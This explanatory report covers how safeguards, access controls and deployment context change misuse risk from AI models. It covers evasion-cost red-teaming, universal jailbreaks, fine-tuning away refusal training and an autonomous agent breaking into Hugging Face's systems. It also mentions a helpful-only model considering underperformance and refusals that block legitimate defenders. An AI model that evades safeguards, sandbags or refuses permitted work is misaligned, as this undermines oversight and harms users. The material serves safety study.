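# How safeguards, access controls and deployment context change the risk from an AI model of fixed capability

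## Why capability alone does not determine risk

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single language model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that hand requests on some dangerous subjects to an older, weaker model. It lifted some of those safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which it released only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Although the underlying model is the same, Anthropic considered only Fable 5 safe for general use.

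AI safety and AI policy both rely on the distinction between what a model can do and how much harm its release is likely to cause. Capability means what a model can do when someone competent tries to get its best performance and nothing blocks it. Risk is expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's harmful capabilities harder to use without removing them, such as training the model to decline certain requests or checking who its customers are. Deployment context covers the users, tools, permissions, oversight and outside defences that surround a model in use. A coding model that can only print text has the same capability as a copy with a company's passwords and internet access, but the copy can do much more damage.

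People caused harm before AI existed, so the relevant quantity is often uplift, the increase in risk from making a model available. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) expresses uplift as the risk with an AI assistant deployed minus the risk without one. It also distinguishes the pre-mitigation assistant, which answers every request, from the post-mitigation assistant, which is the same system with safeguards applied. The difference in risk between the two versions is the amount by which the safeguards reduce risk.

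Much of the risk depends on how people access the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, using an app or an API (a programming interface), so the provider can block or record any request and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so users control any safeguards included in the download. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with trivial effort.

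### The chain from capability to harm

For a model's capability to lead to deliberate harm, someone has to want to cause the harm, get access to the model, get useful help from it and carry out the plan. The defences that might have stopped the plan or limited the damage also have to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred people a year want to mount a certain kind of attack. Half of them get access to a suitable model, a fifth of those get useful help, a tenth of those carry out the plan, and defences fail half the time. The result is one successful attack every two years. If safeguards cut the share who get useful help from a fifth to a fiftieth, the rate falls to one every twenty years, although the model's capability is unchanged. Real cases are more complicated, because people refused by one model can try another, and those determined enough to get past one obstacle are more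 likely than average to get past the next.

Anderljung and Hazell, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, call their version of this sequence the Misuse Chain. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful ends and divide its course into three stages. In the capabilities stage an actor acquires what the misuse requires, including things that have nothing to do with AI. In the harm stage the misuse reaches its victims by some route, which others may be able to block. In the response stage society punishes the perpetrator and helps the victims, and the prospect of punishment may put off the next person. The measures that alter risk act on different links:

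| Link in the chain | What can change it | Stage of the Misuse Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to cause harm | Fear of losing an account, of a report to the police, of prosecution | Response |
| Gets access to the model | Identity checks, limited release, account bans, withdrawal of the model | Capabilities |
| Gets useful help | Refusal training; classifiers that screen requests and answers | Capabilities |
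| Carries out the plan | The model's tools and permissions; controls on chemicals and equipment | Capabilities |
| Defences fail | Email scanners, software patches, removal of harmful content from platforms | Harm mitigation |

The row on carrying out the plan is easy to overlook in discussions of AI. A toxin design does no harm until somebody makes and spreads the toxin, which is why much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors more than information about them. An influence campaign likewise needs social media accounts that look authentic. Accidents fit the chain less neatly because nobody wants the harm. In an accident, how far a mistake can spread usually depends on the tools and permissions around the model and on the people checking its work.

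Measures early in the chain restrict legitimate use in ways that later measures often avoid. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of forbidding a language model from writing anything about violence, which stops some harmful text but also stops people from using the model to analyse novels. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and because of it they prefer mitigation and response wherever those are enough. Restrictions on capabilities are justified when the potential harm is severe, when other measures do too little alone, or when a developer can target the restriction narrowly.

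The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts developers' measures into five families. Four match the table: shaping behaviour through training, detecting and blocking harmful use, controlling access, and supporting defenders elsewhere in society. The fifth, capability limitation, tries to make the model itself less capable, either by removing dangerous material from the training data or by making a finished model unlearn it. A safeguard leaves the capability in place and obstructs its use.

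### What a dangerous-capability test measures

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that someone planning serious harm would need done, and score the results. ExploitBench, one of the tests of this kind that Anthropic ran on its new model, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and must build a working attack. Automatic checks record how many of 16 steps it completes, from running the relevant code to taking full control.

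Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, with safeguards off, completed 10.75 steps on average, compared with 5.56 for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs of the same test, and most interfaces send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. On this kind of task, an ordinary user therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance, about half of what the same weights achieve without safeguards. Separate tests are needed to show how well the classifiers resist attempts to get around them.

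Developers usually run capability tests with safeguards off because refusals and failures look the same in the results. A model that declines to write an attack may be unable to write one, or it may have been trained to refuse, in which case it could write the attack once the safeguards were removed. Evaluators therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. Even this is imperfect, since Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks.

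Testing a model without safeguards also shows what it could help people do if the safeguards failed. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Company safety policies often define capability thresholds on the same basis, assuming no safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets its critical levels at the capabilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures".

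A high score on a capability test does not show that a model will cause harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a completed task is, on its own, little evidence of when a system will attempt that task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the consequences. In one of Anthropic's chemical weapons trials, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with the internet alone. The model gave significant help and the plans looked plausible on paper, but it could not solve the remaining problems of scaling up. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. The trial is better evidence of risk than a question-and-answer benchmark because it compares people with and without the model, but it stopped well short of production.

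*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises the many cybersecurity papers that treat success at a task as direct evidence of risk. In chemistry and biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies the main gap in the evidence as how to get from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates. Comprehensive studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare, expensive and legally difficult, and it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the danger.

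*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, recommends using capability as a stand-in for risk, because a full risk assessment would have to model attackers' resources, the cost of adopting the tools and the balance between attack and defence. This seems sensible as a first filter, since a model that can do very little needs no elaborate study. But it cannot show how risk differs between two deployments of the same model, because the capability is the same in both.

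### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

To justify a release, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail. A safety case for AI misuse can argue either that the model cannot do the harmful thing, or that it can but safeguards keep the risk low.

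*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. To support the claim, a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The model must fail even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the tasks), and must keep failing throughout the deployment. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the red team's ingenuity, and real attackers may later find better software to wrap around the model. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) addresses this by leaving a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and requires a new safety case once improvements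 exceed the margin.

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it cannot give meaningful help towards a serious harm. Its advantage is that it does not depend on who uses the model or whether anyone monitors them. If the argument is sound, it still holds after a thief copies the weights or the developer publishes them. But it fails once models improve enough for tests to show that they can give such help. The developer must then either withhold the model or argue that safeguards make it safe.

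The argument from safeguards draws on two of the four categories of safety argument proposed by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues. Monitoring falls under "control", the claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it. A model's resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) falls under "trustworthiness", the claim that it behaves as intended even though it could do harm. Another category, deference to trustworthy AI advisers, is for much more powerful systems.

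Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argue that safeguards should bring the risk down to about that of an unprotected model at some lower, acceptable level of capability. They estimate the risk from the time attackers must spend getting past the safeguards. Unlike an argument that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, their case assumes that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask, that the red team is at least as skilled and well resourced as those attackers, and that the developer notices and repairs a weakening safeguard in time. A newly discovered jailbreak can suddenly undo some of this protection, so the researchers want testing to continue for as long as the model is in use.

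Anthropic used both arguments for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For known chemical and biological weapons, it treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, and argues that classifiers, access controls and security against theft keep the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible. For novel weapons, it concludes that the model falls short of the company's threshold, the ability to replace scarce world-class experts. It calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and added new biology safeguards even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

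### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without specifying the setting in which the model will operate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, fraudulent email that lures people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email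 scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They make an exception for content that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, where they think training a model to refuse is important.

The argument is strong where harmful and harmless requests are identical, but Narayanan and Kapoor's biological example is now weaker. In 2024 they reasoned that information on making pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts were materials, laboratory work and dissemination. By June 2026, Anthropic believed its model without safeguards could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success, which is more than a search engine offers. Narayanan and Kapoor were right, however, that preventing misuse also restricts legitimate work. They had written that a model would have to refuse all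 bioengineering requests to be certain not to help bioterrorists, and at launch Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic planned to restore the lost usefulness by vetting individual researchers, which establishes who is asking when the model cannot determine this on its own.

Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is too broad, because some interventions make sense at the level of the model, others make sense at the level of the system or its deployment, and choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions, so the dispute is partly about how many there are.

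A harder objection is that some capabilities would be dangerous in nearly any setting. OpenAI's safety policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold in biology by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A single thief or malicious employee could cause serious harm with such a model, even if it were never released. Context still matters, because guarding the weights and limiting which employees can use the model are ways of controlling the setting. But far fewer settings are safe enough, and all of them depend on safeguards that work from the day the capability appears.

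## Estimating how much risk safeguards remove

It is hard to infer risk from a safeguard's block rate, the share of harmful requests it stops, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It is more useful to know how long an attacker needs to get the answers, and whether the attacker is willing to spend that long.

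Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around these two quantities. Red teams measure the evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. Experts estimate how long attackers would persist. A calculation called an uplift model then combines the two to estimate expected harm per year. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, this is one approach among several, alongside inability arguments and efforts to make society more resilient.

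The safety case covers only attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. It assumes a hosted assistant with refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the system daily against newly discovered ones.

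### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of causing the harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer hides these requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. If a request would itself reveal dangerous information, the experts can replace it with a less hazardous one, provided the developer shows that the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

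Members of a red team then try to get useful answers out of the protected assistant. They can word requests however they like, consult other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the assistant without safeguards). For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent, which gives an evasion-cost curve.

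A curve that climbs slowly and steadily means that every answer costs the attacker more work. A curve that stays flat for weeks and then shoots up suggests that the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, after which further answers cost almost nothing. (Stripping the safeguards from downloaded weights is likewise a one-off cost.)

The developer combines the individual curves into a probability distribution, because an average can be misleading. If half of all attackers found a working jailbreak immediately and the other half never found one, the average evasion time would be very long, even though half of the attackers would have the assistant's full help.

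Red-teamers with a stake in a product have a reason not to try hard to break its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors who have a record of breaking safeguards, earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the company. They add a public bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. They also let red-teamers start with whichever requests look easiest. A real attacker needs answers in a particular order, so this choice errs on the side of caution by making the safeguards look weaker than they are.

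### From evasion cost to expected harm

The uplift model compares three scenarios. The developer deploys no assistant in $A_{\text{none}}$, the pre-mitigation assistant in $A_{\text{pre}}$, and the assistant with safeguards in $A_{\text{post}}$. The other symbols are defined below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
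| $D$ | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| $T$, with density $f_T(t)$ | Time an attacker invests in an attempt | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same chance with the bare assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ | The same chance with the protected assistant | Calculation |
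| $r$ | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far | Runs over all possible values |
| $Q$ | Requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the bare assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| $E(r)$, with density $f_{E,r}$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil $r$ requests | Red-team tests |
| $R$ | Risk, as expected damage per year | Calculation |
| $U$ | Uplift, as the difference between two risks | Calculation |

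Clymer and colleagues also use the letter T for the developer's risk threshold, which is a separate quantity. The risk without an assistant is

$$R(A_{\text{none}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The integral takes every length of time an attempt might last, multiplies the chance of success at that length by the share of attackers who persist for that long, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying by $a$ gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by $D$ gives the expected damage. The risk with the protected assistant has the same form:

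$$R(A_{\text{post}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Putting $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the integral gives the risk from the bare assistant. In these symbols, the uplift from the protected assistant is

$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$$

The remaining equation brings in the red team's measurements:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

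An attacker using the bare assistant takes time $r/Q$ to make $r$ requests, and safeguards add $E(r)$ to that time. After the delay, the attacker has the same answers and therefore the same chance of success, so in this calculation safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers give up first. Suppose that an attacker makes two requests a day, so that 60 requests take 30 days, and that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 45 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success on day 75 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards, but many attackers will have given up by then.

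Other researchers use the word "uplift" differently. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow, which corresponds to the gap between $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$. This gap would be the same whether ten or ten thousand people a year tried to cause harm, but the uplift in risk would be a thousand times larger with ten thousand.

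### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some attack. Of these, 50 give up after 30 days, 30 after 90 days and 20 after 180 days. With the bare assistant, the chance of success rises linearly with time to 2% at 180 days. Without the assistant, it reaches only 0.2%. The safeguards double the time each request takes, so an attacker achieves in 180 days with the protected assistant what would take 90 days with the bare one. Setting $D$ to 1 makes the risk a count of successful attacks.

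| Attackers give up after | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with bare assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.03% | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.087** | **0.867** | **0.433** |

The uplift from the bare assistant is 0.867 minus 0.087, or 0.78 successful attacks a year. For the protected assistant, it is 0.433 minus 0.087, or 0.35. The safeguards halve the total risk but remove 56% of the uplift, because some of the attacks would have succeeded without the assistant. The most patient fifth of attackers account for nearly half of the expected successes, so the estimate is sensitive to guesses about a few unusually persistent people.

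The share of uplift removed would still be 56% whatever the number of attempts a year ($a$) or the damage done by each success ($D$), because both multiply every term and cancel out when one uplift is divided by another. These are two of the hardest quantities to estimate, so a developer can compare two sets of safeguards with more confidence than it can predict the number of deaths under either.

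The comparison depends on the shape of the success curves. Delay is most effective against plans that need a long uninterrupted effort, and many projects produce nothing until most of the work is complete. If the chance of success rose with the square of the time spent, still reaching 2% and 0.2% at 180 days, the same doubling would cut uplift from 0.52 to 0.09, removing 83% of it.

### How well the assumptions hold

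Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors overstate the risk.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time. But an assistant that makes an attack easier might also lead more people to try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, allowed for this when modeling one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He multiplied six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

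Righetti then supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from about 1% to 11%, and also gave useful help with planning. In this scenario, the number of people capable of such an attack rose from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.05%. The 1.05% estimate also assumes that everyone except biology PhDs would become twice as willing to try. Multiplying his central values with willingness held constant gives about 0.7%, so a large part of the increase depends on a guess about motivation. One of the eleven people who reviewed the model thought that raising the willingness estimates was too speculative. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

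The uplift model leaves out any effect that the assistant or its safeguards have on how many people try. If the protected assistant in the worked example led another 50 people a year to try, its uplift would be 0.56 instead of 0.35. Safeguards may also deter some people from trying.

It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. An assistant might instead save the attacker money, or make a successful attack worse. In a second scenario, Righetti added AI help with finding more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rose from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people. Clymer and colleagues use the same $D$ with and without the assistant, so a developer who followed their equations exactly would miss most of that increase.

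Another assumption is that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes can be calculated without it, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected. But one attacker can publish a jailbreak that makes safeguards easier for everyone else to evade. An uplift of 0.35 a year could therefore mean one extra success roughly every three years, or a decade in which safeguards hold, followed by several successes close together after a universal jailbreak spreads. In the second case, the outcome depends on how quickly the developer responds.

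The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with the bare assistant. Real attackers might instead skip the questions that the safeguards protect best, look up the answers in a textbook or ask another company's assistant. Any of these would make $p_{\text{post}}$ higher than the equation implies. Letting red-teamers choose the easiest requests corrects for some of this, though probably not for the use of other assistants on the hardest questions.

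The same assumption produces an absurd result when safeguards are very strong. In the worked example, a tenfold delay removes all of the uplift, and a twentyfold delay makes the calculated uplift negative, as if deploying the assistant had prevented attacks. But an attacker facing a delay that long would probably carry on without the assistant. A sensible calculation would therefore keep $p_{\text{post}}$ at or above $p_{\text{none}}$.

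Clymer and colleagues also assume that an attacker benefits from only a fixed number of requests a day. In their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three. The assumption is plausible for laboratory work, where an experiment may take days and the next question depends on the result, but less so for hacking, where software can act on many answers almost immediately.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. This excludes fast harms, which could be over before the developer notices that a safeguard has failed. Clymer and colleagues leave those as an open question. They also say that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. An attacker may then need only one or two lapses in the safeguards, rather than a reliable way around them. Harms with many routes are also difficult to assess, since no set of test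 requests will represent them all. One partial solution is to test the route that most resembles legitimate work, on the theory that attackers who cannot get help with that one are unlikely to get help with the others.

The calculation does not cover skilled attackers, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices. Anthropic could not have made that argument for the model behind Mythos 5, given the help it expected the unprotected model to give expert teams. An expert may need fewer answers than a novice, and a well-funded team could hire people to find jailbreaks while the rest of the work continues, so that evading the safeguards would add little to the total time.

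### Combining safeguards tested separately

Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. For example, if the developer kept banning its red-teamers, the red-teamers would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and results would vary widely between them.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by converting bans into time. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them whenever they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty comes from a second test, in which a different red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the red team cannot try. If a red-teamer spends 40 hours fulfilling 20 requests and triggers five bans, and each new account takes 10 hours to obtain, the evasion-cost curve shows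 90 hours for 20 requests.

Daily retraining against new jailbreaks needs a different adjustment. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could work through every test request in one afternoon, before any retraining, while a real novice who benefits from only three answers a day would lose the jailbreak after a few answers. In the test, the developer therefore retrains the system every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. This makes the test more realistic only if the assumption of three useful requests a day is correct.

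Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates gives the share of harmful requests that get past both only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a classifier also misses 10%. If the two failed independently, 1% of harmful requests would get past both. But the requests that get past refusal training may be the well-disguised ones, which the classifier is also more likely to miss. If the classifier misses 60% of the requests that get past refusal training, then 6% of harmful requests get past both. To measure the combined failure rate, the developer has to test the classifier on requests that have already defeated the refusal training, or test the two together.

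Safeguards can also share a single point of failure. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, bans depend on incidents the classifiers record, so a jailbreak that fools the classifiers also avoids the bans. Their test accounts for this because red-teamers incur the time penalty only when they trigger a ban. A developer who multiplied the classifiers' miss rate by the share of attackers who escape a ban would count the same protection twice.

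*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a similar problem on the attacker's side. It divides a cyberattack into steps that each succeed or fail, and combines their probabilities. Some early steps, such as gathering information about the target, arguably cannot fail, but how well attackers do them affects their chances later. If AI improves one of these steps, the step's success rate stays at 100%, so the modellers have to add the benefit to later steps by hand. The model also does not capture how a partial failure early in the attack can make later steps harder. The paper recommends that future models represent these connections explicitly.

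### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

Many inputs to these calculations are expert opinions, and researchers have tried to check how reliable they are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which a team changed three of its own estimates for a cyberattack scenario and gave the result to an expert, with a warning that some numbers might be false. In all three cases, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. The experiment suggests that review can catch large errors, but three estimates and one forewarned reviewer are very little evidence, and experts can agree on an inaccurate estimate.

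A more direct approach is to ask experts how much safeguards would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median rose to 1.25%. With a set of mitigations also in place, it fell to 0.4%.

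On these figures, the mitigations remove about 90% of the increase. They combine a requirement that developers keep the weights of frontier models private, measures against jailbreaks, and a legal requirement in major economies that companies making synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of AI safeguards. Experts might have expected most of the benefit to come from screening, which would stop some attackers even if every AI safeguard failed.

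Screening also makes it harder to compare the 0.4% with the original 0.3%, because it would stop some attackers who never used AI and so lower $p_{\text{none}}$ as well as $p_{\text{pre}}$. If screening alone cut the risk without AI help from 0.3% to 0.2%, the remaining uplift from AI would be 0.2 percentage points, rather than the 0.1 points found by subtracting the original 0.3%.

The institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected AI to do this until after 2030, and the median expert had said that it would raise the annual risk of an epidemic to 1.5%.

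Forecasters then made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much AI would help with practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from summer 2025, several with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%.

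The trial does not set a limit on what newer models can do, and with success rates this low it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does show that experts can be wrong by a factor of five about $p_{\text{pre}}$, which the rest of the uplift calculation depends on. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected risk to rise more slowly than skill. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would roughly double, to 0.7%. This may be partly because they counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and such accidents do not depend on how much help a novice attacker can get.

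## Refusal training and limits on fine-tuning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Because the training changes the model's weights, a downloaded copy also refuses these requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text includes chemistry textbooks and security research, and a model fresh from pretraining will continue a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. The developer then trains the model on example conversations, including some in which a harmful request is refused. This adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely after similar requests. Usually, the model then writes several answers to each request, people or other AI systems score them against a written policy, and further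 training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more common. Developers also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program, and pair them with helpful answers, because otherwise the model tends to refuse anything that contains a worrying word.

Refusal training gives a refusal the same score whether or not the model could have answered, so it has little effect on the knowledge of chemistry or microbiology stored in the weights. Developers mostly want to keep that knowledge because students and hospital laboratories also need it.

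A model needs little further training to bring the answers back, which is good evidence that the knowledge survives refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with access to the weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove such safeguards within minutes. That is far too few examples to teach a model virology, so they can only change whether it uses what it has already learned.

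### What a model can't check

A model has little information about a user beyond the text of the conversation. It can't verify the user's identity or job, or look up what they asked from another account. The company running the app may add standing instructions saying that all its users are doctors, but the model can't verify that either. Refusal training therefore teaches a model to react to what people write, which attackers can word however they like.

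Better training can't help a model tell legitimate users from malicious ones when both describe the task in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people a month send a model the same request to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Of these, 990 are testing their own employers' systems and ten are criminals. The model can refuse everyone, which blocks the 990 legitimate users, or help everyone, including the criminals. If it refuses only people who state a malicious purpose, it will stop careless criminals, but others can leave out their purpose or invent a legitimate one.

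Refusals work better for requests that hardly anyone has a good reason to make. If a model refuses to give detailed help with weaponising a pathogen, the public loses little. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders spend much of their time handling the same material as attackers.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem while responding to a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had got into part of the company's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face doesn't say whether the models refused or separate filters blocked the requests, but its explanation that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an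 incident responder from an attacker" would apply to either.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not yet know which model the intruder had used, but it noted that no usage policy had restrained the intruder. The company also said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

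### How much refusals vary between models

GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, can also help people who intend harm. In August 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of their tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and SaferAI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in capability on such tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

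A month earlier, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had reached a more mixed verdict in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its answers tended to contain less relevant detail than they had without the jailbreak.

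CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten browser-attack tasks from ExploitBench, each with a limit of 300 messages, and the model never refused. These tasks involve the same kind of work as some of the malicious requests but include no stated intent to harm anyone. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request isn't framed as malicious. The lack of stated intent probably also explains some of the difference from SaferAI's result, since benchmark tasks rarely mention a criminal purpose.

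In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure even though it might have misled an attacker.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models can't be attributed entirely to refusal training. CAISI ran the US models as the public gets them, with any separate classifiers switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added filters. This fairly compares what an ordinary user can get from each, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Next Web's account of SaferAI's test also leaves unclear whether Claude's refusals came from its training or from separate classifiers.

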